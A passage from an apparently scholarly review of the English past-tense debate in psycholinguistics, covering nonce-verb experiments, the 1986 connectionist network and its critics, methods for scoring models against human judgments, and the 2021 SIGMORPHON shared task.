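The dual-route account and the graded rules differ on whether some regular forms should sound better than others. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, tested this with 58 nonce verbs. To choose the verbs, they combined common beginnings and endings of English syllables into a large set of possible verbs, ran their program on all of them, and picked ones for which its predictions differed widely.

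Of the 58 verbs, 41 were the core of the test. Ten, including "blafe" and "wiss", were in islands of reliability for regular verbs only. Eleven, including "gleed" and "spling", were in irregular islands only. Ten more, such as "bize", were in both, and the last ten, such as "gude", were in neither. The other 17 verbs included some that resembled "burn" and some that speakers might inflect by analogy with a single existing verb.

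The made-up verb "ploamph" sounds strange even without -ed. Albright and Hayes wanted to avoid this problem, so they chose ordinary-sounding made-up verbs and had people rate the bare stems. According to Blything and colleagues, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.006) with the ratings of the past tenses, so an odd-sounding stem could not explain a low rating for a past tense.

In the first experiment, participants heard each verb in a short dialogue and filled a gap in a sentence like "My friend Sam ___ once, and he loved it." For "rife", most said "rifed" and a few said "rofe" or another irregular form. The share of participants who produced each form was its production probability. In the second experiment, participants again produced a form and then rated two or three candidates from 1 to 7. *Are we there yet?* gives the candidates for "scride" as "scrided", "scrode" and "scrid".

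People strongly preferred regular forms throughout. They also rated regular forms higher on regular islands and irregular forms higher on irregular islands. Across the 41 core verbs, the program's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.75 for regular forms and 0.57 for irregular ones. The correlations with production probabilities were 0.70 for regular forms and 0.33 for irregular ones. Albright and Hayes report the two kinds of form separately because pooling them would give a high correlation even to a program that merely ranked every regular form above every irregular one.

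The surprising result was for regular verbs, because a single rule that ignores sound does not explain why "blafed" should be better than "gudded" or any other -ed form. Supporters of the dual-route account could reply that a regular form sounds worse when it has a good irregular rival, which is how Prasada and Pinker had explained similar dips in their own data. Albright and Hayes found such trade-offs, equally strong in both directions, but these did not account for the whole effect on regular forms.

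This contradicts Prasada and Pinker's experiments less than it may seem to. They had shown that people will add -ed to any verb, however odd, and the graded rules also predict this, because the broadest rule has no restrictions on sound. Albright and Hayes's program gives correct past tenses for "ploamph" and "smairg". It also handles "out-Bach", whose final sound does not occur in English verbs, by generalising from similar sounds such as "f" and "k". The 2003 data also show that some ordinary-sounding verbs take -ed more easily than others. That counts against the strict dual-route account but is compatible with the looser version, in which stored regular forms give mild help.

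Albright and Hayes also ran the Generalized Context Model on their verbs, and it did worse than the graded rules. They argue that it can't pick out patterns that depend on one part of a word, such as a verb's last sound, because it compares whole words. They also found that it sometimes favoured an implausible past tense because of one very similar existing verb. These are good arguments against whole-word similarity, but they don't rule out analogy in general, though Albright and Hayes also tried another analogical program, Skousen's Analogical Model of Language, and found no settings that gave a good match.

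The verbs were also chosen using the graded-rule program's own predictions, so the experiment tests that program closely but may not compare it fairly with a rival. Averages can also hide differences between people. If 20% of participants say "gled", every participant may be slightly drawn to it, or a fifth of them may always favour irregular forms. Rácz, Beckner and colleagues, in *Morphological Convergence as On-Line Lexical Analogy*, report that people vary considerably in how much they prefer irregular forms, and that playing a game with an automated partner shifts their preferences for nonce verbs. Such variation does less to explain the differences between regular verbs, since the same people heard both "blafe" and "gude".

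### What children did

Adults may use clever analogies in a laboratory, so several researchers have tested children too. In *Children's judgments of regular and irregular novel past-tense forms* (2010), the psychologist Ben Ambridge had children aged six to seven and nine to ten rate a regular and an irregular past tense, such as "fleeped" and "flept", for each of 40 made-up verbs on a five-point scale. Both age groups rated irregular forms higher when the verb resembled existing irregular verbs. Only the older group clearly rated regular forms higher when the verb resembled existing regular ones.

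The younger children might not yet have built up enough regular verbs to compare, or they might have found rating hard. Blything and colleagues avoided the rating problem by having children speak instead. They tested 72 children in four age groups from three to ten, using 40 of Albright and Hayes's verbs. Each child watched cartoons of animals doing odd things and heard a commentary such as "The duck likes to bredge", which broke off at "So yesterday he ..."

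Blything and colleagues found that children were more likely to choose a regular past tense over an irregular one when the verb resembled existing regular verbs. This held whether they measured resemblance with the Generalized Context Model or with the graded rules. Resemblance to irregular verbs had no significant effect under either measure. The researchers conclude that children as young as three form regular past tenses by analogy with stored ones, without needing a separate -ed rule.

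But the evidence for three-year-olds is thin. The analysis excluded the many responses that were not past tenses. In the two youngest groups, the most common answer was a present-tense form such as "bredges", and the three- and four-year-olds gave a regular past tense on only 27% of trials. Across all ages, irregular forms made up 4% of responses, or about 115 out of 2,880, and the analysis depends on when children chose them over -ed. Blything and colleagues did not analyse each age group separately. They suggest that the task may have encouraged regular answers, which could also explain why similarity to irregular verbs made no difference.

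The studies also differ on how the effect of similar regular verbs changes with age. In Ambridge's ratings the effect grew. In the later production data it shrank under the Generalized Context Model's measure and stayed level under the graded-rule measure.

Blything and colleagues argue that the looser dual-route account, which allows speakers to store regular forms, is the single-route account with a default rule added. It predicts that similarity should matter more for irregular forms, which come only from analogy, than for regular forms, which can come from either a rule or analogy. But in Blything and colleagues' data and in Albright and Hayes's adult ratings, similarity mattered at least as much for regular forms. Blything and colleagues accept that their results cannot separate analogy from many graded rules, since the measure taken from the Minimal Generalization Learner worked as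 well as the other measure.

### What each account predicts

The table takes the strict version of the dual-route account and the versions of the two programs that count each verb once.

| Account | Verbs that sound similar | Frequency | Odd-sounding verbs such as "ploamph" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-route | Similar irregular verbs make forms like "gled" likelier. Similar regular verbs do not affect -ed, though a strong irregular rival can hold it back. | Frequent irregular forms are easier to retrieve and block the rule more reliably. The frequency of regular verbs does not matter. | People add -ed as readily as to any other verb, and the result sounds only as odd as the stem. |
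| Graded rules (Minimal Generalization Learner) | Both regular and irregular forms improve when the verb falls on an island of reliability. Only sounds near the change matter. | More verbs following a pattern raise confidence in it. How often each verb occurs does not matter. | The broadest -ed rule still applies, with a lower score than on a regular island. |
| Analogy (Generalized Context Model) | Both regular and irregular forms gain from every similar verb, wherever in the word the similarity lies. | More verbs making a change raise its total. In a token version, common verbs weigh more. | No verb is close, so -ed wins by weight of numbers and not because of any strong resemblance. |
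| Tolerance Principle | Similarity matters only in deciding which words a rule covers. A productive rule applies equally to all of them. | The number of different words and exceptions that the learner knows decides whether a rule is productive. | People add -ed once the rule has passed the threshold. |

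## The 1986 past-tense network and the objections to it

The single-route account became prominent because of the 1986 network, which Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe as an alternative to the linguistic orthodoxy about rules. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that a rule describes what speakers do. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, although the wax contains no statement of the rule.

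### How the network makes a past tense

The network takes a verb stem, coded as a pattern of units that are on or off, and produces a second pattern that represents the past tense. Words vary in length and the order of their sounds matters, but the network has a fixed number of units and cannot represent order directly. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. If # marks the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. The overlaps preserve the order, so the network can treat the triples as an unordered set.

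Using a unit for every possible triple of sounds would have required too many connections. Thirty-five sounds make 42,875 triples, and connecting each to every other would take about two billion connections. Rumelhart and McClelland instead described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel, and gave each unit a triple of features. For example, one unit comes on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. Both "came" and "pit" switch it on, so what the network learns from one word also affects the other. After dropping redundant combinations, they had 460 units for the stem and 460 for the past tense. They also blurred the code by switching on many units that only partly matched a triple, so that learning would spread further.

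Every stem unit connects directly to every past-tense unit, which makes 211,600 connections. When a stem comes in, each past-tense unit adds up the strengths, or weights, of its connections from the stem units that are on. The further this total exceeds the unit's own threshold, the more likely the unit is to come on:

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold) / T))

Rumelhart and McClelland set T at 200, so a unit whose total input is 200 above its threshold turns on 73% of the time. This randomness slows learning, so regular verbs keep influencing irregular ones for longer.

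All the weights start at zero. During training, the program compares the network's output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit is off and should be on, the weights from the active stem units go up by 1 and the unit's threshold goes down by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, these changes are reversed. If the unit is right, nothing changes. This procedure is the perceptron rule, which Frank Rosenblatt developed around 1960.

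The network's output is a set of active units that almost never matches a word exactly. To follow its progress through training, Rumelhart and McClelland chose four candidate past tenses for each irregular verb, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved" for "give", and a separate program scored how well each one accounted for the active units. They estimated that having the network build its own answers throughout training would have taken over three years of computing instead of 260 hours. So when they report that the network overregularised "give", they mean that "gived" and "gaved" together fitted its output better than "gave" did. They did not show that the network would have produced "gived" without the list of candidates.

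### The dip and the training schedule

Rumelhart and McClelland first explained the dip with a toy network of eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern has three active units: one from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap the last, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 patterns, only 1-4-7 is an exception, and it stays as it is.

Rumelhart and McClelland gave a toy network 18 patterns to learn, 17 of which required it to swap 7 and 8. The exception, 1-4-7, kept its 7. They first trained the network on just 1-4-7 and 2-5-8, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. With only two patterns to learn, it made no difference that one was an exception. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds it was wrongly changing the 7 in 1-4-7 to an 8, because the other 17 patterns pushed the weights towards the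 swap. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right.

The schedule for English verbs worked the same way. Of the 506 verbs, 98 were irregular. The network first trained for ten rounds on ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 less frequent verbs, 76 of them irregular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. They held back the last 86 verbs for testing. Adding the 410 verbs raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. For about the next 20 rounds, the regularised forms of the frequent irregular verbs scored higher than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

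Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that the sudden growth in the network's training vocabulary exaggerated the change a child goes through. Children hear all kinds of verbs from the start, but the two assumed that a child can learn the past tense only of verbs already mastered in the present, and that the number of these verbs grows very quickly at some point.

Pinker and Prince checked that assumption against samples of speech from Adam, Eve and Sarah at five stages, and from a fourth child, Lisa. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent rise before the errors began. Their parents also used irregular verbs several times as often as regular ones, whereas the network's training gave every verb equal weight after the first ten rounds. Plurals were further evidence against the assumption. Irregular nouns are rare even among common words, so they never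 dominate a child's vocabulary, yet Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots". Samples of this size probably miss many of the rarer verbs a child knows, which are mostly regular, so the true share of regular verbs may be above half, but a jump from 20% to 80% would still have shown up.

Plunkett and Marchman answered this objection in 1991. Their network had a layer of hidden units between input and output, and they trained it by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. They used invented verbs of four kinds: arbitrary pairs like "go" and "went", verbs that did not change, verbs that changed a vowel, and verbs that took an ending. They varied the number of verbs of each kind and how often each occurred, but kept the mix constant during training. The network still got individual verbs right, then wrong, then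 right again, because different kinds of verb changed the same connections in different directions. A network can therefore show small dips in accuracy without a sudden change in its training input.

*From Rote Learning to System Building* (1993), by the same two researchers, describes a network trained on a small vocabulary that was gradually enlarged. At first the network reproduced the verbs it had trained on but extended no pattern reliably to new ones. As the vocabulary grew, it began to add the regular ending to new verbs and sometimes to irregular ones. On this account, children's errors should begin once they know enough regular words. Brian's plural errors fit this, but Marcus and colleagues' data on past tenses do not. Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 schedule, but a network can overregularise without a sudden change of input.

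### Errors that resemble children's

Rumelhart and McClelland also compared the network with children on each type of verb. Preschoolers overregularise verbs like "blow" most, and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least. The order was much the same for the network just after the new verbs were added to its training. Pinker and Prince calculated a rank correlation of 0.77 with the children's order for the first five rounds of that phase, but only 0.31 for the next five and 0.14 for the ten after that. They got 0.71 with a cruder predictor that only counted how many irregular verbs in the training list share each vowel change.

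The match in order between the network and children is weak evidence about whether a learner has rules, because any learner that grows more confident in a pattern as it meets more examples would produce a similar order. Pinker and Prince sketched a rule-based learner of this kind, which works much like Albright and Hayes's later program.

Pinker and Prince had a stronger argument about "ated". During training, the network's scores for forms like "ated" rose relative to those for forms like "eated", and there is some evidence that children's errors shift in the same direction. The network produces "ated" by blending, because it assembles the past tense in pieces and can include both a vowel change and an -ed. Pinker and Prince thought, as Marcus and colleagues later did, that children instead mistake "ate" for a plain verb. Children who do this should add other endings to it too, and the psychologist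 Stan Kuczaj heard his son say "ating", "wenting" and "thoughting". A network that only makes past tenses cannot explain those errors. Errors like "ated" also almost disappeared in one of Kuczaj's experiments, in which children heard the plain verb after "will" and had to give the past tense.

The average score of the network's own "ated" forms never passed 0.15, below the 0.2 that Rumelhart and McClelland treated as the minimum for a likely response. But Brian's "droved" suggests that mistaking a past form for a stem may not explain all the children's errors either.

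### Verbs the network had not met

The program took 28 hours to assemble its own answers for the 86 verbs held back from training. Rumelhart and McClelland gave each answer a strength between 0 and 1 and considered those above 0.2. These included the correct past tense of some irregular verbs, such as "wept" and "clung", as well as the overregularised "weeped" and "clinged".

The regular verbs went less well, though how badly depends on the scoring. The results for all 72 were as follows:

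| Answers above 0.2 | Regular verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 | "mailed" and "membled" |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | "slept" for "slip" |
| None | 6 | "jump", "soak" |

Pinker and Prince accept only the first row, which gives 67%. Accepting the second row too gives 83%. Both figures are far below adult performance, since any adult can give the past tense of "soak". Rumelhart and McClelland anticipated this objection, noting that children are not perfect either and that Berko's children gave the regular form for only 51% of her invented verbs. But those children mostly repeated the verb unchanged, which is a much milder error than "membled". Pinker and Prince add that children improve as they grow up, while the network had already been trained on 336 regular verbs at least 190 times each.

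The network over-irregularised some verbs, giving "slept" for "slip" and "sept" for "sip". It had trained on "sleep", "keep" and "sweep", and it extended their vowel change to similar verbs. Four of its answers to the 72 regular verbs were errors of this kind. Xu and Pinker found such errors at a rate of about 0.2% in children's speech, although the children had heard most of the verbs before. Pinker and Prince concluded from the network's errors that it had learned to apply minor patterns strongly before it had mastered the main one.

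They blamed the network's failure to produce a past tense for "jump" and "soak" on a more basic problem, its lack of anything that stands for a verb in general. A rule can add -ed to any verb. The network has only connections from particular sound features to other sound features, so if a new verb shares too few features with the training verbs, or shares them with verbs that form their past tenses in different ways from one another, no answer stands out.

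Prasada and Pinker (1993) tested this weakness. People added -ed to invented verbs like "ploamph" almost as readily as to verbs like "plip". The 1986 network often failed to add it when a verb sounded unlike the ones it had trained on. This is a serious mismatch, even though Albright and Hayes later found that some regular forms sound better to people than others.

Prasada and Pinker's criticism applied to more than the 1986 network. If a network generalises only by similarity, it is hard to see how an ending could become the default unless it were very common, and a default need not be common. Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty replied in *Default Generalisation in Connectionist Networks* (1995) that this limit applies to networks without hidden units. In the 1986 network, each output unit can only add up separate contributions from the stem's features. Hidden units can respond to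 combinations of features, so a network that has them can learn to reserve a vowel change for a tight family of similar words and treat all words outside such families alike. Hare, Elman and Daugherty's networks learned a default ending even when the default was not the largest class.

This shows that a network can learn a default under favourable conditions. The irregular words have to form recognisable families, and the regular words have to vary enough in sound that the network still gives unusual-sounding words the regular ending. English largely meets both conditions, but the reply extends to other languages only if their vocabularies do too.

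Testing models' accuracy on unseen verbs settled less than either side hoped. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* compared neural networks with a program that builds decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a word's sounds, and concluded that the program generalised better. A different network design then beat the program.

### Faults of the code and faults of networks

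Some of the failures come from the triples. As Kirov and Cotterell retell one of Pinker and Prince's examples, the Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal", meaning "straight", and "algalgal", meaning "ramrod straight". The triples in "algal" are #al, alg, lga, gal and al#. The longer word has the same five, with three of them repeated, but a unit that is already on cannot record a repetition, so the two words have the same code. The reverse problem arises with "slit" and "silt", which contain the same four sounds but share no triples. Breaking the triples into features only partly fixes this.

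These objections rule out coding words as triples but not networks in general, because a network that takes in sounds one after another, as Kirov and Cotterell's does, does not need triples. Kirov and Cotterell also mention a suspicion that the 1986 network had not finished learning. Its calculations are simple enough that other training procedures could guarantee finding the best weights, so some of its errors may come from its training rather than its design.

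Pinker and Prince had a broader objection, that the 1986 network could learn to reverse every word, so that "pit" becomes "tip", as easily as it could learn to repeat words unchanged. Languages commonly form words by adding something to an intact stem, but none does so by reversal. A learner that starts with the notions of stem and ending would be expected to keep the stem intact, whereas the network has to learn this as it would any other pattern.

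They also objected to giving the past tense a network of its own. The choice between a "t" and a "d" sound in "walked" and "jogged" follows the same principle as the choice between "s" and "z" in "hawks" and "dogs", and English also applies it in possessives and in verbs like "hits". Separate networks would each have to learn it from scratch. In 1999 Kim Plunkett and Patrick Juola trained one network with hidden units on both the plurals and the past tenses of English one-syllable words. It learned to match the sound of the ending to the end of the stem, and after an early period without errors it occasionally overregularised some irregular nouns and verbs. A network can therefore share a principle across endings, and the objection applies to the narrowness of the 1986 task.

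A network that receives only sounds cannot distinguish "ring" from "wring", although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". The Minimal Generalization Learner also works from sound alone and has the same problem, so this objection applies to the input rather than to networks as such. Adding information about meaning would distinguish the two verbs, but Pinker and Prince thought it would also make verbs with similar meanings tend to have similar past tenses, which "hit", "strike" and "slap" do not. In their view, the model needs to record only that "ring" and "wring" are different words, and they argued that networks which represent a word only as a bundle of features have no good way to do that.

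Pinker and Prince's most far-reaching objection is difficult to refute because it would also apply to some networks that succeeded. They allowed that a better network might one day get English right. But if it did so because its designers had built in stems, endings and distinct words, they would regard it as a way of running rules on different hardware, and the rules would still be the explanation. They found an early case in the 1986 network. The blurring of its code always kept a sound together with one of its neighbours, which helps because sounds in real languages mostly affect the sounds next to them, but nothing about networks in general called for it.

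By that standard, a network's accuracy matters less than how much its designers built into it. Kirov and Cotterell set aside whether a network has rules, arguing that any system that picks up predictable patterns could be called rule-governed. But their network has no built-in knowledge of sounds, so in this respect it relies less on its designers than the 1986 network did.

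## How a new-word test for a model is built and scored

The 1986 network's "membled" was obviously wrong. Most later networks make fewer such obvious errors, so researchers test them by giving the model and people the same invented words and calculating how closely the model's scores follow people's answers. The result depends on how the designer chooses the words, trains the model, questions the people and calculates the match, and some of these choices can change which model matches people best.

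### Choosing the words

The quickest way to make a nonce word is to change one or two letters of a real one. A program can also generate strings that follow the language's sound patterns. UniMorph's *Shared Task on Morphological Reinflection 2021* (2021), the plan for a contest described below, favours Albright and Hayes's method of drawing test words from different islands of reliability.

Words unlike any real verb are a harder test because a model has no similar verb to copy, but people may rate them lower just for sounding odd. Albright and Hayes's ordinary-sounding verbs avoid that problem but can't reveal the weakness that the 1986 network showed on "ploamph". *Are we there yet?* suggests a stricter test with verbs like "out-Gorbachev".

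The designer must also decide whether to present words by spelling or by sound. UniMorph's plan relied mainly on sound, citing evidence that people extend patterns to new words by how the words sound. It allowed spelling in languages such as Polish and Finnish, where letters follow pronunciation closely. Two models that both use sound may still start with different information. The Minimal Generalization Learner comes with a table of features that groups "t" with "k" and "d" with "g". Kirov and Cotterell's network gets only a symbol for each sound and must learn which sounds are alike.

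People may also use information that the model lacks. Wilson and Li (2021), in *Were We There Already?*, noticed that people seemed to give lower ratings to regular past tenses of English nonce verbs ending in "t" or "d". One such verb was pronounced "vined", which already sounds like a past tense, so adding -ed may have seemed to mark the past twice. A program that only learns how stems turn into past tenses has no basis for lowering the rating. A large language model can have information that people lack, because its training text may contain nonce words from published experiments.

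### Choosing the training list

Most designers show the model each verb once, because people seem to generalise from types, meaning distinct verbs. Corkery and colleagues also tried showing verbs to Kirov and Cotterell's network in proportion to how often people use them, which worsened the match with people's production probabilities. Using the logarithm of frequency, which narrows the gap between common verbs like "have" and rarer ones, left the match about the same.

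The choice of training verbs also matters. Kirov and Cotterell's list lacks 50 of the 218 irregular verbs on Albright and Hayes's list, including "do". Corkery and colleagues preferred the longer list and trained on all of it, since adults know all these verbs when they meet a new one. A researcher who wants to measure accuracy on unseen real verbs has to leave some out of training. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann kept back a tenth of the irregular verbs for tuning and another tenth for testing. Their networks therefore had a fifth fewer irregular verbs than an adult could use as patterns for "gleed" or "spling".

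### Production or ratings

Suppose 20 people all find "splung" nearly as good as "splinged" but slightly prefer the regular form. Asked for one past tense, all 20 may say "splinged", giving it a production probability of 1 and "splung" a probability of 0. On a seven-point scale, the same people might rate "splinged" 5.5 and "splung" 5. Ratings show the second choice, but only for forms the experimenter offered. The highest-rated form can also differ from the one produced most often, as it did when German speakers rated plurals.

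Researchers usually compare a model's output with the kind of human data it is most like. A network that writes out a past tense resembles a person producing one. The Minimal Generalization Learner scores each form separately, and the scores for one verb don't add up to 1, so they look more like people's ratings.

Which model does best can depend on the measure. *Not quite there yet* (Calderone, Hathout and Bonami, 2021) lists correlations for Albright and Hayes's 41 core verbs. The Generalized Context Model does worse than the graded rules on ratings, where it scores 0.45 for regular forms and 0.49 for irregular ones, and on the production of regular forms. But it does better on the production of irregular forms, with 0.52 against 0.33. With only 41 verbs, that difference could well be chance, but it weakens the case against analogy, which Albright and Hayes made mostly from ratings.

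### Turning a network into speakers

The simplest thing to record from a network is its best answer. This is enough to calculate accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the network scored "gled" almost as high as "gleeded" or much lower.

A network like Kirov and Cotterell's writes a word one sound at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next sound a probability. A researcher can therefore force it to write any chosen form, such as "scrid" for "scride", and multiply the probabilities along the way:

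p(form | verb) = p(s₁ | verb) × p(s₂ | s₁, verb) × ... × p(sₖ | s₁ ... sₖ₋₁, verb)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the k sounds of the form. The product gives a value even for a form that the network would almost never produce.

Longer forms tend to get a lower product of probabilities, because each extra sound multiplies it by another number below 1. If every sound has a probability of 0.9, the five sounds of "scrid" give 0.59 and the seven of "scrided" give 0.48. Wiemerslage and colleagues correct for this by taking the k-th root of the product, where k is the number of sounds, which gives 0.9 for both forms.

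The correction can change which form scores higher. If the products are 0.10 for "scrid" and 0.05 for "scrided", the network would write "scrid" twice as often, but the corrected scores are 0.63 for "scrid" and 0.65 for "scrided". A five-sound form that the network would write once in a hundred times gets a corrected score of 0.40, so the score is no longer a share of answers. Wiemerslage and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of a human rating and average it over ten copies of each network, trained from different random seeds.

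To imitate how people produce word forms, researchers treat each copy of the model as a speaker. Wiemerslage and colleagues, like McCurdy and colleagues, took the top answer from each copy and counted how many copies gave each form. Corkery and colleagues instead drew 100 random answers for each verb from each of 50 copies, according to the probabilities the copy assigned, for a total of 5,000 answers per verb.

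Counting top answers and sampling can give very different results. If every copy of the model gives "gleeded" a probability of 0.7 and "gled" 0.3, "gleeded" gets 100% of the responses when top answers are counted and about 70% when answers are sampled. Counting top answers assumes that each speaker always gives the same past tense for a verb, while sampling assumes that a speaker's answer can vary. Albright and Hayes's averages don't show which assumption is true of people.

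Copies of a model also probably don't differ from one another as speakers do. People differ partly because they have heard different verbs, whereas the copies in these studies all trained on the same list and differed only by chance, for example in their starting weights. But treating one copy as the average speaker, as Kirov and Cotterell did, is riskier still, because Corkery and colleagues found that the match with people varied widely from copy to copy.

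### What the scores leave out

For most made-up verbs, the fully trained networks in *Are we there yet?* gave their top answer a probability above 98%. Corkery and colleagues suspect this is because training gives the network one right answer for each verb, while the test compares its output with the spread of people's answers. They reject training a network on that spread, though it would surely improve the match, because children hear only the established past tense.

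Such confident networks make correlations fragile. Most of these studies use Spearman's correlation, which replaces scores with ranks and measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of verbs, and d is the difference between a verb's rank among people and its rank in the model. The following numbers are invented, and they give the probability of the regular form for three verbs:

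| Verb | People | Model | Model after a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

People rank the verbs A, B, C and the model ranks them C, B, A. The differences in rank are 2, 0 and 2, so Σd² is 8 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/24 = −1. Changing two of the model's values by 0.002 gives it the same ranking as people and raises ρ to +1. But the model still regularises verb C about 99% of the time, while people do so half the time, and the average gap between the model and people is still 0.26.

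Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, has the same problem. It swings from −0.96 to +0.96 in this example because it also isn't affected by how small the differences between the model's scores are overall. With 58 verbs a complete reversal is very unlikely, but part of the ranking may still be noise.

Corkery and colleagues devised another measure, complete recall at five, which is the share of verbs for which the network's five likeliest past tenses include every form that Albright and Hayes had suggested. For "murn" the five included both "murned" and "murnt", so the verb counted. For "nold" they included "nolded" and "neld" but not the unchanged "nold", so that verb didn't count. Because the measure compares only forms of the same verb, a tiny shift in one verb can't affect the result for another. But it doesn't account for how often people choose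 each form, and it also varied between copies of the network.

The choice between Spearman's and Pearson's correlations matters even for a program that gives the same scores on every run. When Corkery and colleagues compared the Minimal Generalization Learner with people's production probabilities, Spearman's correlation was 0.35 for regular forms and 0.36 for irregular ones, while Pearson's was 0.62 and 0.14.

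Researchers usually follow Albright and Hayes in calculating these figures separately for regular and irregular forms, but separate correlations can miss differences in how often models and people produce each kind of form. A model that gave every regular form exactly half the probability that people do would correlate perfectly with them on regular forms, while greatly overproducing irregular ones. Reporting the average share of each kind of form as well helps to reveal this difference.

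High accuracy on real words doesn't show that a model behaves like people on invented ones. Wiemerslage and colleagues compared five network designs on two kinds of English past tense and five German plural endings. Across the 35 combinations, the correlation between accuracy on real words and the match with people's ratings was close to zero (−0.17). Accuracy depends only on the top answer, and two networks with the same top answers can rank the rest completely differently.

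### The 2021 contest

The organisers of the contest for which UniMorph published its plan made many of these choices. Their workshop proceedings, SIGMORPHON (2021), present the invented-word part of the contest as a way to find out whether the best inflection programs learn as people do. Entrants had to predict how native speakers would rate past tenses of invented verbs in English and Dutch, and past participles in German. Kodner and Khalifa also list Russian, but the entrants describe only these three languages. Each verb came with one regular and one irregular form, such as "snelled" and "snelt" for "snell".

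For each language, entrants received tens of thousands of real inflected forms and a set of nonce forms with people's ratings, which they could use for tuning. They then had to score a second set of 138 nonce forms in English, 166 in Dutch and 266 in German, without seeing the ratings.

The organisers did not use a correlation. For each language they fitted a beta regression, a statistical model for outcomes that lie between 0 and 1, to predict people's rescaled ratings from an entrant's scores. The regression gave each verb its own baseline, so that a verb whose forms all got low ratings would not distort the result. They ranked the systems by the Akaike information criterion:

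AIC = 2m − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of people's ratings under the fitted regression, and m is the number of quantities that the regression had to estimate. Lower values are better, and the organisers added them up across languages. These are the values for the six systems that Wilson and Li and Calderone and colleagues entered:

| System | English | Dutch | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded rules | −62.2 | −76.5 | −135.0 |
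| Network that predicts only the pattern of the inflected form | −43.0 | −66.0 | −98.8 |
| Number of real words that follow the pattern | −40.7 | −36.8 | −72.9 |
| Resemblance to real past forms | −37.5 | −64.9 | −12.9 |
| Network that writes the whole form | −33.4 | −60.0 | −16.1 |
| Probable inflection classes of the verb | −46.0 | −30.3 | −14.8 |

The values are comparable only within a column, because the languages had different numbers of test forms. Wilson and Li's graded rules won overall and were the best entry for English and German. Their program is a Minimal Generalization Learner without the part that learns rules of sound, so a design from 2002 beat all the neural networks entered. However, Wilson and Li helped the program by adding a penalty for verbs that already sound like past-tense forms, and they set its size using the ratings supplied for tuning. The penalty came from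 two linguists looking at the ratings, and a rival system could have used it too.

Calderone and colleagues entered the next four systems in the table. Their best, which came second overall, predicts only the inflection pattern, which for many German participles is "ge-", then the stem, then "-t". A similar network that writes the whole word came second to last. Calderone and colleagues suspect that the stem explains the difference, since speakers may hesitate over an ending but hardly ever forget the stem they have just heard. When a network writes the whole word, its score also includes the probabilities of the stem's sounds, which have little to do with the inflection.

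The entrants intended the third system, which only counts how many real words follow a pattern, as a crude baseline, but it came close to their best network in English. The scoring may have favoured it. As they describe it, one regression covered a language's regular and irregular forms together, so a system could do fairly well just by scoring common patterns above rare ones. Albright and Hayes had separated the two kinds of form to prevent this.

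Another entry by Wilson and Li, described in the SIGMORPHON proceedings, came last overall but second in English. It may have ranked low overall partly because the Dutch and German training data used one character for the "g" sound and the test data used another that looks almost the same. A program that matches characters would have treated this common sound as one absent from the training data.

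### Objections and proposed remedies

Kodner and Khalifa's doubts about using adult participants and rating scales apply to this contest. Their solution, a contest on real words the following year, avoids both problems but can't be used to compare preferences among several acceptable forms.

Another weakness is that these tests cover few languages. Wiemerslage and colleagues warn that their findings from English and German may not hold elsewhere, and they recommend testing more languages and other kinds of inflection. The 2021 contest added Dutch, which is closely related to English and German.

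Wiemerslage and colleagues also point out that researchers usually choose a network's settings to maximise accuracy, and they suggest choosing settings that give a plausible spread of answers instead. If a designer uses people's answers to choose those settings, a good match with the same answers is no longer evidence that the model generalises as people do. The contest takes a reasonable precaution against this by using rated forms for tuning and unseen forms for the final score.

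A program's designers may choose test words that suit it. To guard against this, Wilson and Li wrote a procedure that looks for words likely to prove their own program wrong. It combines the beginnings and endings of real one-syllable English verbs, discards any results that are real verbs, and keeps items that differ by one sound from a verb like "sting" and rhyme with a verb of that family. It then separates the words to which the program's "sting"–"stung" rules apply from the near misses, to which none apply.

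For example, the program gives "lung" as the past tense of "ling" a confidence of 0.67 and "shung" for "shing" 0.61. It has no such rule for "fing" or "ving", because no existing verb of this type has a sound like "f" or "v" just before the vowel. Among verbs like "sleep", it gives "gept" for "geep" a confidence of 0.85 but has no rule that would turn "feep" into "fept". Some near misses, such as "smink", already sound odd in English, so the researcher would have to allow for people's ratings of the bare stem.

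If people rate "fept" about as highly as "gept", the program's rules are too narrow. If they dislike both, Wilson and Li suggest that the rules may be too broad, which could favour a model that stores detailed examples.

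## Recurrent networks and transformers on the English past tense

In 2018 Kirov and Cotterell trained a modern network on the English past tense, the task the 1986 network had failed at. Over the next four years three other teams trained similar networks on nearly the same English verbs and tested them on Albright and Hayes's 58 invented verbs. The teams mostly agree about how the networks handle regular verbs, but disagree about irregular verbs and about how closely the networks resemble people.

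### From stem to past tense

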